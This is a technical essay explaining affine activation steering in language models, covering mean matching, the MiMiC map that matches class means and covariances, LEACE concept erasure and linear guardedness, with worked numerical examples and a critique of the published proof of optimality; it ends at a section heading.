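# Matching the Mean and Covariance of Activations in Affine Steering

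## Activations, concept classes and steering

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Prompting changes the input and fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but steering usually changes neither. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers on such techniques in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They preferred the broader term "representation engineering" because some of the methods write the edit into the weights.

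Most steering methods add one fixed vector to a model's activations. To match the mean and covariance, an engineer runs two collections of texts through the model, for example toxic and harmless comments, measures the mean and covariance of the activations for each, and computes a single affine map that gives the toxic collection the mean and covariance of the harmless one. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues brought this map to language model steering in *Representation Surgery* (ICML 2024) and named it MiMiC, for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. Mathematicians had known the formula since the 1980s from optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. The paper's contribution was to work out which affine map changes a language model's activations least while making the two classes match, first in mean alone and then in both mean and covariance.

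### From a text to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of d numbers for every token, called an *activation* and written h. The literature also calls it a representation or a hidden state. The size d is 768 for BERT-base, an early Google model, and 4,096 for the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. An activation is a point in d-dimensional space, with the d numbers as its coordinates.

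A single run of a model produces many activations. Wehner and colleagues index each one by its layer, the component within the layer that produced it, and its token position, and steering requires choosing among them. A twenty-token sentence gives twenty activations from one component of one layer, but comparing kinds of text requires one per text. For GPT-2 and Llama 2, Singh and colleagues kept the last token's activation. These models process text from left to right, so only that activation can depend on the whole text. For BERT, which uses context from both directions, they kept the activation of an extra marker token at the start of every input.

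The main alternative is to average the activations of all the tokens in a text. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* and found it more robust than the other methods they tried. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also averages over tokens. A few older methods take the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens instead.

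The choice between averaging activations over tokens and using the last token's activation matters particularly for covariance. Averaging over many tokens evens out the differences between them, so averaged activations normally vary less than last-token activations from the same texts. An engineer who measures covariance on one kind of vector and then steers the other kind is correcting for a covariance that the steered activations may not have.

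### Two clouds and their shapes

Suppose people have labelled each text in a set as toxic or non-toxic. Each text gives one point, and the labels divide the points into two clouds. The *source class* is the cloud that the engineer wants to change, here the toxic one. The *target class* is the cloud that the source activations should come to resemble. The mathematics works with either cloud as the source, and swapping the two classes gives a map in the opposite direction.

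The mean of the source class, μ₁, is the average of its activations, coordinate by coordinate. It marks the centre of the cloud. The covariance of the source class, Σ₁, describes how the points scatter about that centre:

Σ₁ = E[(h − μ₁)(h − μ₁)ᵀ],

where E stands for the average over the class and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The result is a square table with d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of two deviations, that of coordinate i from its mean and that of coordinate j from its mean. On the diagonal i equals j, and the entry is simply the variance of one coordinate. The target class has a mean μ₂ and a covariance Σ₂, defined the same way. Because each pair comes from one class alone, statisticians call these class-conditional statistics.

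A two-dimensional example illustrates the quantities in the table. Suppose the source cloud is centred at (0, 0), with variance 4 in the first coordinate, variance 1 in the second and covariance 0. It forms a horizontal ellipse, twice as long as it is tall. Suppose the target cloud is centred at (3, 1), with variance 2.5 in both coordinates and covariance 1.5. Because the covariance is positive, points to the right of the centre tend to lie above it, so the ellipse tilts upward to the right. It has the same shape and size as the source ellipse but is rotated by 45 degrees, with variance 4 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. The coordinate variances alone don't show this tilt, since a round cloud with variance 2.5 in every direction has the same coordinate variances but covariance 0.

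The classes that people care about sometimes seem to differ in shape. Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the standard deviations of activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that they differed. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports a test on whole covariance matrices. It divides the size of the difference between two classes' matrices by the average size of the matrices, so that 0 means identical shapes, and compares the result with values from random groupings of the texts. For clearly distinct domains, Shakespeare among them, the measure was 1.24 in a GPT model and 1.27 in BERT, far above any value from the random groupings. For another comparison, the difference was about a third as large and did not hold up reliably across models. Differences in covariance may be much smaller for distinctions that people draw within one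 kind of text than for well-separated topics.

The same paper gives a hypothetical example of a difference between classes that comparing means can miss. A coordinate stays consistently high for hate speech and varies widely for everything else, but its average is the same for both.

The spread of activations is also related to how well steering works when the method doesn't correct for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects activations for 36 behaviours onto the line through the two class means. Activations clustered tightly around their class means when steering worked well, but when it worked badly, the two classes overlapped and had high variance along the line. This is a correlation across datasets, so it doesn't show whether reshaping the distributions would have improved steering in the bad cases.

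### Shifts and affine maps

A *steering function* takes an activation and returns a changed one, which the model uses in place of the original. The most common kind adds a vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to find a vector, scale it to length one, multiply it by a strength that the user picks, and add the result at every token during generation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists more recent alternatives, including rescaling activations, rotating them, and steering only when some condition holds.

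*Mean matching* is additive steering with no free parameters. It adds μ₂ − μ₁ to every source activation, so that the mean of the source activations matches the mean of the target activations. Most earlier methods closely resemble it. Of the eight that Rodríguez and colleagues tabulated, six leave the scale of the activations unchanged and differ only in how they compute the vector.

An *affine map* is a function h → Wh + b, where W is a d × d matrix and b is a vector. W can stretch, squeeze, rotate or shear a cloud of activations, and b then shifts the result. Affine maps keep straight lines straight and ellipses elliptical, so they cannot bend a cloud or split it in two. Mean matching is the special case in which W is the identity matrix and b is μ₂ − μ₁, so the map only shifts the cloud.

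An affine map h ↦ Wh + b sends the mean μ₁ to Wμ₁ + b. It sends a point's deviation from the mean, h − μ₁, to W(h − μ₁) because b cancels, so the covariance Σ₁ becomes WΣ₁Wᵀ. The new covariance doesn't depend on b, so a pure shift (W = I) leaves it unchanged.

In the two-coordinate picture, mean matching moves the flat ellipse to (3, 1) without rotating it. The steered points have variance 2.5 both along and across the rising diagonal, while the target has variance 4 along it and 1 across it. Some of the steered points therefore land where target activations are rare. Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate this overshooting and undershooting on toy data.

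A second option rescales each coordinate separately. Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.79 and the second by 1.58 gives both a variance of 2.5, as in the target, but their covariance remains 0, so the steered cloud is round while the target cloud is tilted. Rodríguez and colleagues steer large models with a method of this kind, and *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that such a method cannot rotate the cloud.

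More than one full matrix W can reproduce the tilt. Rotating the source cloud by 45 degrees about its centre and then shifting it produces the target's mean and covariance exactly. So does stretching the cloud along one well-chosen axis, squeezing it along the perpendicular axis, and then shifting it. Beyond the shift, the rotation moves points by an average squared distance of 2.9, and the stretch by 0.9. In any number of dimensions, the MiMiC formula gives the matrix, written W*, that achieves the match with the smallest average squared distance.

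If the two covariances are equal, the matrix that changes the activations least is the identity, and the procedure reduces to mean matching. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, therefore interpret difference-in-means steering as tacitly assuming that the two classes have identical covariances. *Topological Steering* (2026) likewise argues that a global shift is optimal only under restrictive conditions, such as when each class forms a single cluster and the classes have similar covariances.

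### Two uses

Singh and colleagues tested their maps on two kinds of problem, and the choice between a shift and a full affine map has different effects in each.

In the first application, a classifier should treat two groups of people alike. The main dataset consists of short biographies scraped from the web, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. A language model turns each biography into an activation, and a simple classifier predicts the profession from it. If the activations of men's and women's biographies differ systematically, the classifier may recognise a given profession more reliably in one group than in the other. Steering moves the activations of men's biographies onto the women's class before the classifier is trained. The choice to move the men's activations rather than the women's is close to arbitrary. The results did not appear very sensitive to it in preliminary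 experiments, and the researchers attach no normative meaning to it. A second dataset contains tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and the classifier should predict sentiment equally well for both dialects.

The second use is to make a model generate less toxic text, which means moving activations from the toxic class toward the non-toxic one. Singh and colleagues contrast steering with concept erasure, an older approach that removes a concept from the activations so that a simple classifier can no longer detect it. Erasure is sensible for gender bias, but it could backfire for toxicity, since a model that no longer distinguishes toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. They steered GPT-2 large at every step of generation, changing only the activations that a *gate*, a rule applied at run time, assigned to the toxic class.

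The two uses also differ in what happens after the edit. The steered activation of a biography goes to a classifier, and the process ends there. During generation, the steered activation helps determine the next token, which becomes part of the input for every later one, so a poor edit can do damage at many steps. BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 are all small and, by 2026, old models.

### What the extra matrix costs

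Two classes of text differ in their mean activations and may also differ in covariance. A shift can match the means but doesn't change the covariances. Is it worth matching those too?

Matching the covariance as well as the mean requires estimating many more numbers. With d = 768, a mean has 768 entries and a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct ones. With d = 4,096, the matrix has about 8.4 million. The engineer has to estimate all of these for both classes from labelled texts. Steering then involves multiplying by a large matrix at run time, whereas a shift needs only an addition.

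Some researchers have avoided estimating the full covariance. Rodríguez and colleagues learn their maps from hundreds of samples and treat each coordinate separately, citing the difficulty of estimating transport maps in high dimensions. Abdullaev and colleagues start from the full affine map in their theory, applied cluster by cluster, but drop the covariances in practice because the matrices are large and noisy in high dimensions. Singh and colleagues used the full map and found that it clearly beat the shift on gender bias but made little difference on dialect.

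## Mean matching as the smallest sufficient change

Two theorems explain why an edit as simple as mean matching can be enough. Under a loss such as log loss, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal. And among all maps that bring the source mean to the target mean, adding the difference between the means to every source activation changes the activations least.

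### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor gives each activation h a score, wᵀh + a, where w is a vector of d weights and a is a number. Logistic regression, for example, converts the score into a probability that the text is toxic. A loss function measures how poorly the score fits the true label. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one.

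A predictor can also ignore the activations and give every text the same score. If one text in ten is toxic, the best constant guess under log loss is a probability of 10 percent, with an average loss of 0.33. Activations *linearly guard* a concept if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Ravfogel, who also worked on MiMiC, had earlier defined guardedness for log loss with co-workers. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) extended the definition to every loss that is convex in the score, including log loss and squared error. A convex loss is one whose graph never bends downwards.

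They proved that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when all the classes have the same mean. Suppose the toxic and non-toxic classes both have mean m, and take any linear predictor with score wᵀx + a. The loss is convex in the score, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss within the toxic class is at least the loss at the average score, wᵀm + a. The same holds within the non-toxic class, with the same average score. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives every text the score wᵀm + a.

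Now suppose that the means differ. Let p be the share of source texts, and let z be 1 for a source text and 0 for a target text. Start from the best constant guess under log loss, which has w = 0, and change w slightly. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w is

E[(p − z)h] = p(1 − p)(μ₂ − μ₁).

This is not zero, so a small step of w in the direction μ₁ − μ₂ lowers the loss, and a linear predictor beats the constant guess. Belrose and colleagues use a similar argument for any number of classes.

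### Loss, accuracy and subgroups

The theorem covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose activations have a single coordinate. In the source class it is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In the target class it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both means are 0, so no linear predictor has lower log loss than a constant guess. But classifying positive activations as source is right 90 percent of the time. This rule doesn't help under log loss because the misclassified activations lie nine times as far from zero as the others, so any slope that lowers the loss on the correctly classified activations raises it by at least as much in total on the rest. Singh and colleagues informally describe guardedness as the inability of a linear classifier to recover the concept above chance, which is too strong if "above chance" refers to accuracy.

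*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen source activation scores higher than a randomly chosen target activation. In the example above, the coordinate itself has an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, but a logistic regression trained to its optimum on those activations would output a constant and get exactly 0.5. Such a probe, trained on the data used to fit the edit, will therefore perform at chance on that data, whatever happens on new texts. The means come from a sample, and He and colleagues point out that the guarantee may not hold beyond that sample.

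Guardedness also concerns each class as a whole, so subgroups can still differ. Suppose that 80 percent of the women in a set of biographies are nurses and 20 percent are surgeons, with the proportions reversed for men. Suppose also that male and female nurses have the same mean activation, as do male and female surgeons. The women's overall mean then weights nurses four to one over surgeons, and the men's does the reverse. The two overall means are equal only if nurses and surgeons have the same mean, and then no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at the profession either. An edit that equalises the overall means but preserves a linear signal for the profession must therefore leave a gender difference within at least one profession. He and colleagues proved that this conflict arises whenever a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute are statistically associated. After erasure,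 they found attribute differences within task classes in all four general-purpose vision models that they tested on photographs of faces. The bias that Singh and colleagues measure is also a difference between men and women of the same profession, so equal overall means don't guarantee that it disappears.

### Erasing a concept and steering toward a class

Mapping every activation to zero would guard any concept, but it would destroy everything else in the activations too. Researchers on concept erasure therefore look for the guarding map that changes the activations least. Belrose and colleagues found the best affine one and named it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

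r(h) = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled. Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix with non-negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^−½ is its inverse, or a pseudoinverse if Σ has none. P is the projection onto the direction Σ^−½(μ₂ − μ₁). The formula centres the activation, rescales it so that the pooled cloud has variance 1 in every direction, keeps only the component along which the class means differ, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from h. (Singh and colleagues reprint the formula with Σ^½ and its inverse swapped, which is a slip.)

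Write δ for the mean difference μ₂ − μ₁. With two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

LEACE moves each activation along δ, by an amount that depends on the activation, onto a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the activation space. This projection is oblique because δ is generally not perpendicular to that surface.

Belrose and colleagues use four points in two dimensions to show the difference from an ordinary perpendicular projection. The last column here adds what mean matching does to the same points.

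| Class | Activation | After LEACE | After mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Source | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Target | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Target | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The class means differ only in the second coordinate. A perpendicular projection sets that coordinate to 0, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead sets it to the value of the first coordinate, which is correlated with it and carries no information about the class, with an average squared change of 1.

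The table also shows how erasing differs from steering. LEACE makes the two classes coincide at points where neither had activations before, while mean matching moves the source points onto the target points and leaves the target points in place. In general, LEACE sends both class means to the pooled mean μ. If a dataset contains as many toxic as harmless texts, μ is the midpoint between the class means, so LEACE moves the harmless and toxic classes equally far toward each other on average.

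Erasing toxicity therefore doesn't make a model non-toxic, because nothing in the erased activations favours the harmless continuation. Singh and colleagues warn that erasure could even increase toxic output, but this remains a conjecture, since their main comparison on toxicity doesn't include an eraser. There is evidence that erasure can remove a distinction a model needs. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B, the model's loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

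Steering in Singh and colleagues' sense changes only the source class, so it needs a gate. LEACE applies the same map to every activation and needs no labels after fitting. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on generative models, uses "steering" more broadly to include removing concepts, and presents the usual steering recipe for that purpose as a special case of LEACE. It also notes that erasure methods don't naturally extend to replacing one concept with another.

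### The cheapest way to equalise the means

The target class stays fixed, so the problem is to find the affine map h → Wh + b that gives the source class the mean μ₂ with the smallest average squared change, E‖h − Wh − b‖². Singh and colleagues showed that the solution is the shift h → h + μ₂ − μ₁.

The constraint on the mean is Wμ₁ + b = μ₂, so b = μ₂ − Wμ₁. Substituting this into the change gives

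h − Wh − b = (I − W)(h − μ₁) − δ.

The deviation h − μ₁ averages to zero over the source class, so the cross term vanishes when one squares this expression and takes the average. The cost is

tr[(I − W) Σ₁ (I − W)ᵀ] + ‖δ‖²,

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. No choice of W affects ‖δ‖². The trace is never negative, and it is zero exactly when WΣ₁ = Σ₁. The identity matrix satisfies this condition, and it gives b = μ₂ − μ₁. Singh and colleagues reach the same condition with Lagrange multipliers.

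For the two ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (3, 1), shifting the source class to match the means moves each point a squared distance of 3² + 1² = 10. Matching the covariance as well adds at least 0.9 to the mean squared distance. Collapsing the whole source class onto the single point (3, 1) would also equalise the means, but the mean squared distance would be 15.

If Σ₁ has full rank, meaning that the source activations vary in every direction, W = I is the only solution. Otherwise there are others, of the form

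W = I + X(I − P₁), b = μ₂ − Wμ₁,

where P₁ is the projection onto the directions in which the source class varies and X is any d × d matrix. (The 2024 paper prints the two factors in the opposite order, which does not satisfy WΣ₁ = Σ₁.) The extra term has no effect on the source class itself, because h − μ₁ has no component outside those directions. It can affect other activations, such as a new toxic text that lies outside the span of the labelled ones. This happens easily with estimated covariances. Five hundred toxic texts give a covariance matrix of rank at most 499, so in a model with d = 4,096 the data leave W undetermined in at least 3,597 directions. Choosing X = 0 gives the plain shift, which treats every activation alike.

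A nonlinear map can't do better either. Let f be any function whose output has mean μ₂ over the source class. The squared length of a vector is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality

E‖f(h) − h‖² ≥ ‖E[f(h) − h]‖² = ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖².

The shift attains this lower bound. Any map that attains it must move every source activation by the same vector, so it is the same shift on that class. When equal means are the only requirement, no nonlinear map can therefore improve on the best affine one.

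Nora Belrose, of the AI research group EleutherAI, published a closely related result in 2023, which Singh and colleagues cite as concurrent with theirs. She found the smallest edit of any kind that equalises the means when the true label of every activation is available and both classes may move. This edit is also a shift along δ, and it moves the source class by (1 − p)δ and the target class by −pδ. When the classes are equally large, each moves half of the way, and the average squared change over all activations is ‖δ‖²/4. The average for mean matching is larger, at ‖δ‖²/2, because it keeps the target class fixed.

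Belrose warns that the edit can add information about the concept that a nonlinear classifier can use, because the direction in which an activation moves depends on its label. In preliminary experiments, deep networks that she trained from scratch on the edited data often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Mean matching with true labels should have the same problem, since the label decides whether an activation moves.

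An earlier EleutherAI post gives a reason for shifting along δ that doesn't depend on keeping the change small. An engineer usually doesn't know which linear score the rest of the model computes from an activation. But if that score detects the target class better than a constant guess, under a convex loss that penalises errors in the usual direction, its weight vector must have a positive inner product with δ, so adding δ raises the score. An edit in any other direction would lower at least one score of this kind. The argument assumes that later layers read the concept linearly, which is a simplification for a deep network.

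### What the shift leaves untouched

After the shift, every source activation has the same deviation from its class mean as before. The source class therefore keeps its covariance Σ₁ and all its higher moments (the averages of products of three or more deviations), which capture features such as lopsidedness and heavy tails. Distances between source activations don't change either, so any clusters within the class remain.

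In the single-coordinate example, the two means already agree, so mean matching leaves the activations unchanged and the simple threshold still sorts 90 percent of them correctly. Matching the covariance wouldn't help either, because the variance is 9 in both classes and they differ only in higher moments. Covariance matching would help with the two ellipses, whose covariances still differ after the mean shift. A classifier can detect that difference by multiplying the two coordinates together. Singh and colleagues noted that guardedness against linear classifiers offers no protection against nonlinear ones, and they also required equal covariances.

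## The affine map that matches mean and covariance

To equalise the covariances as well as the means, a map has to meet two conditions. The condition on the mean, Wμ₁ + b = μ₂, determines b for any choice of W, so every candidate has the form T(h) = μ₂ + W(h − μ₁). The condition on the covariance is

WΣ₁Wᵀ = Σ₂.

Singh and colleagues state it as equality of the second moments, the class averages of hhᵀ, which comes to the same thing when the means agree. Among all the matrices that satisfy it, their Proposition 4.2 picks out the one that moves the source activations by the smallest average squared distance:

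W* = Σ₁^−½ (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ Σ₁^−½.

This is the MiMiC map. The proposition assumes that Σ₁ and Σ₂ have full rank. The formula is right, but the proof in the 2024 paper contains two mistakes about which matrices satisfy the covariance condition. A sound derivation must first find all of these matrices.

### All the matrices that match

Suppose that W satisfies the condition, and let Q = Σ₂^−½ W Σ₁^½. Then

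QQᵀ = Σ₂^−½ (WΣ₁Wᵀ) Σ₂^−½ = Σ₂^−½ Σ₂ Σ₂^−½ = I.

A matrix with this property is *orthogonal*. It rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. Solving for W gives

W = Σ₂^½ Q Σ₁^−½,

and putting this back into WΣ₁Wᵀ returns Σ₂ for every orthogonal Q. The solutions therefore correspond one to one with the orthogonal matrices.

The three factors act on a deviation h − μ₁ from right to left. Σ₁^−½ *whitens* the source activations, giving them variance 1 in every direction, as LEACE does with the pooled activations. Q rotates the whitened activations, and Σ₂^½ gives them the covariance of the target class. Rotating whitened activations doesn't change their covariance, so the covariance condition doesn't restrict the choice of Q.

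With one coordinate, Q is either 1 or −1, so W is either σ₂/σ₁ or −σ₂/σ₁, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. The negative solution also flips the class about its mean. With two coordinates there are infinitely many solutions, one for each angle of rotation and one for each reflection. With d = 768, W has 589,824 entries, but the condition gives only 295,296 equations because both of its sides are symmetric matrices. This leaves 294,528 degrees of freedom.

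### The cost of each solution

For any map that gives the source class the mean μ₂, the average squared change is ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + tr[(I − W)Σ₁(I − W)ᵀ]. This is the expression that mean matching minimises. Multiplying out the trace and replacing WΣ₁Wᵀ with Σ₂ gives

cost = ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2 tr(WΣ₁).

Only the last term depends on W, so the map with the smallest mean squared distance between original and steered activations is the one with the largest tr(WΣ₁). This trace is the average of (h − μ₁)ᵀW(h − μ₁), the inner product between an activation's deviation from its class mean before the edit and its deviation from the new mean afterwards. It is large when activations that lay far from the mean in some direction still lie far out in roughly the same direction after steering.

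If the new deviations had no linear relation to the old ones, the trace would be 0 and the map would move activations by an average squared distance of ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂. Any map with zero trace moves activations by the same average squared distance as replacing each one with a target activation picked independently at random.

### Maximising the trace

Substituting W = Σ₂^½ Q Σ₁^−½ and moving one factor to the other end of the product, which doesn't change a trace, gives

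tr(WΣ₁) = tr(QM), with M = Σ₁^½ Σ₂^½.

The task is to find the orthogonal Q that maximises tr(QM). Any square matrix has a singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁, …, s_d, the singular values. Here they are all positive because both covariances have full rank. Let R = VᵀQU. Then

tr(QM) = tr(RS) = r₁₁s₁ + r₂₂s₂ + … + r_dd s_d.

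R is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal and none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum is therefore at most s₁ + … + s_d, and it reaches that value only if every diagonal entry of R is 1. The only orthogonal matrix with this diagonal is the identity, so R = I and the best Q is VUᵀ.

Now Σ₂^½ = Σ₁^−½M = Σ₁^−½USVᵀ, and therefore

W = Σ₂^½ V Uᵀ Σ₁^−½ = Σ₁^−½ (U S Uᵀ) Σ₁^−½.

The matrix in brackets is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and its square is US²Uᵀ = MMᵀ = Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½, so it is the square root that appears in the formula for W*. The argument uses only the means and covariances, so the activations need not follow a Gaussian distribution. W* is compared only with other affine maps.

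Statisticians know the task of finding the best orthogonal matrix as the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, use the same minimisation for a different purpose, the study of regression when the data shift. They define the Bures distance between two covariance matrices through

B² = tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2 tr((Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

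and recall that B is also the smallest distance between Σ₁^½ and Σ₂^½Q over all orthogonal Q, when one treats each matrix as a long list of numbers. In steering, the cheapest map that matches both moments costs ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + B². The shift alone costs ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖², so B² is the price of matching the covariance.

### What kind of matrix W* is

W* is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are positive. It therefore stretches or squeezes the cloud by a positive factor along each of d mutually perpendicular axes, without any separate rotation or reflection.

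Only one of the many solutions has this property. Suppose that W is symmetric with positive eigenvalues and that WΣ₁W = Σ₂. Then Σ₁^½WΣ₁^½ is also symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and its square is

Σ₁^½ W Σ₁ W Σ₁^½ = Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½.

A matrix with positive eigenvalues has only one square root whose eigenvalues are also positive, so W must equal W*. Abdullaev and colleagues call W* the only positive definite solution of the covariance equation, which also has solutions that are not positive definite.

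The same argument shows that swapping the two classes turns W* into its inverse. If both maps use the same means and covariances, the map fitted from harmless to toxic text exactly undoes the map from toxic to harmless text.

The displacement of a single activation is

T(h) − h = (μ₂ − μ₁) + (W* − I)(h − μ₁).

An activation at the class mean moves by exactly the mean difference, as in mean matching. Every other activation also gets a correction, which is proportional to distance from the mean along any fixed direction. These corrections average to zero over the class.

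### A worked example

Take μ₁ = (0, 0) and μ₂ = (3, 0), with Σ₁ = diag(4, 1) and Σ₂ = diag(1, 4), where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The source cloud is wide and the target cloud is tall. Here Σ₁^½ = diag(2, 1), and Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½ = diag(4, 4), whose square root is diag(2, 2). Hence

W* = diag(½, 1) · diag(2, 2) · diag(½, 1) = diag(½, 2).

The map halves the spread of the first coordinate and doubles that of the second. The mean squared distance it moves an activation is 9 + 5 + 5 − 2 · 4 = 11.

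A quarter turn gives the same mean and covariance. Its matrix has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), so it sends a deviation (x, y) to (−y, x) and swaps the variances of the two coordinates. Its trace term is 0, so the mean squared distance it moves an activation is 9 + 5 + 5 = 19.

Four equally likely activations at (±2, ±1) have exactly the source mean and covariance, so anyone can check these costs by hand.

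| Source activation | Mean shift only | Map with W* | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (2, −1) | (5, −1) | (4, −2) | (4, 2) |
| (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| (−2, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (4, −2) |
| Average squared change | 9 | 11 | 19 |
| Covariance afterwards | diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 4) | diag(1, 4) |

W* and the quarter turn produce the same four points. They differ only in which source activation ends up at which point, and the conditions on the mean and covariance don't constrain that. W* moves the activations on the right by a squared distance of 5, less than the shift does, and those on the left by 17.

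The assignment matters because an activation encodes more than the concept the engineer wants to change. Suppose the first coordinate tracked a text's formality and the second its length. After the quarter turn, the original text's formality would determine the second coordinate, and later layers would process a formal text as if it were long. W* rescales each coordinate but keeps the order of the texts along it.

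In this example, a solution where Q is a rotation by an angle θ has cost 19 − 8 cos θ. The cost ranges from 11 for W*, where θ = 0, to 27 for −W*, where θ = 180°. If Q is a reflection, the cost is always 19.

The range is much wider in a real activation space. For a uniformly random Q, tr(QM) has mean 0 and variance (s₁² + … + s_d²)/d. When all the singular values are equal and d = 768, the standard deviation is 1/768 of the maximum. Nearly every matrix that matches the mean and covariance, unlike W*, is then about as disruptive as replacing activations with random target activations.

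In the tilted-ellipse example from the beginning, Σ₁ = diag(4, 1) and the target has variances of 2.5 and covariance 1.5, so the axes of the two ellipses don't line up. The rows of W* are (0.77, 0.33) and (0.33, 1.44). This map stretches the cloud by a factor of 1.57 along an axis at 67.5 degrees to the horizontal and squeezes it by the same factor in the perpendicular direction. The stretching axis is halfway between the target's long axis, at 45 degrees, and the source's short axis, which is vertical.

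### The published proof

Singh and colleagues prove Proposition 4.2 in an appendix, following their proof for mean matching. They argue that the problem is convex, set the derivatives of a Lagrangian to zero, and check that W* solves the resulting equations. In a convex problem, any solution of those equations is a global minimum, so this would show that W* is optimal.

The problem isn't convex, however. Singh and colleagues correctly show that WΣ₁Wᵀ is a convex function of W, in the matrix sense. But while the points where a convex function is *at most* some value form a convex set, the points where it *equals* that value generally don't. For example, w² is convex, but w² = 1 has two separate solutions, 1 and −1. In the worked example, diag(½, 2) and diag(−½, −2) both satisfy the covariance condition. Their midpoint, the zero matrix, doesn't, because it would collapse the whole class onto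 one point.

The argument does work when the constraint is linear in the matrix, as it is for mean matching. *MidSteer* also uses it successfully for a constraint on the covariance between the activations and a concept label. That constraint is linear because steering with a matrix A multiplies the covariance by A only once, whereas WΣ₁Wᵀ contains W twice.

The other mistake comes at the end of the proof. Singh and colleagues conclude that W* is unique because Σ₁ has full rank, and add that "the objective is actually irrelevant" because the constraints alone determine the solution. The quarter turn is a counterexample, since it also turns diag(4, 1) into diag(1, 4) but has an objective value of 19 instead of 11. The constraints don't determine the map even in one dimension, because flipping a class about its mean leaves its variance unchanged.

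Singh's 2025 master's thesis, *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, is based on the 2024 paper and reprints the proof. It corrects the sign of one derivative but keeps the claim of convexity and the remark about the objective.

The Lagrange equations themselves are sound, and they contain what the proof needs. If Z is the matrix of multipliers for the covariance condition, they reduce to

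Z + Zᵀ = I − W⁻¹.

Singh and colleagues derive this equation but don't use it to narrow down W. Its left side is symmetric, so W⁻¹ is symmetric, and so is W. This rules out the quarter turn. For a symmetric W, the covariance condition makes Σ₁^½WΣ₁^½ a symmetric square root of Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½. If the eigenvalues of that product are all different, the product has 2^d symmetric square roots, one for each choice of signs for s₁, …, s_d, and tr(WΣ₁) is the sum of the singular values with the chosen signs.

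The Lagrange equations therefore have many solutions. Taking all signs positive gives W*, which minimizes the objective, and taking all signs negative gives −W*, which maximizes it. The tilted ellipses have four solutions, with objective values of 0.94, 5.76, 14.24 and 19.06, excluding the contribution from the mean shift. A minimizer exists because the orthogonal matrices form a closed and bounded set, and it must satisfy the Lagrange equations. Comparing the traces of the solutions then shows that the minimizer is W*. The published proof omits this comparison.

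A small change also makes the problem convex. On the set of matrices that satisfy the covariance condition, minimising the cost is the same as maximising tr(WΣ₁), which is linear in W. We can then relax the condition so that the steered class has at most the target's variance in every direction, which makes the set convex. In the trace argument, R can now be any matrix that doesn't lengthen any vector. Its entries still can't exceed 1, so the maximum is still at W*. The cost has to be rewritten before the condition is relaxed. Otherwise, the minimum would be at W = I whenever the target class has more variance than the source class in every direction, and the covariances wouldn't match.

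The mistakes don't affect the 2024 experiments, because the formula is right. Singh and colleagues computed their map with Python Optimal Transport, an open-source library. The remark about the objective could still mislead an engineer, because it suggests that any matrix with the right effect on the covariance will work.

### Whitening and recolouring

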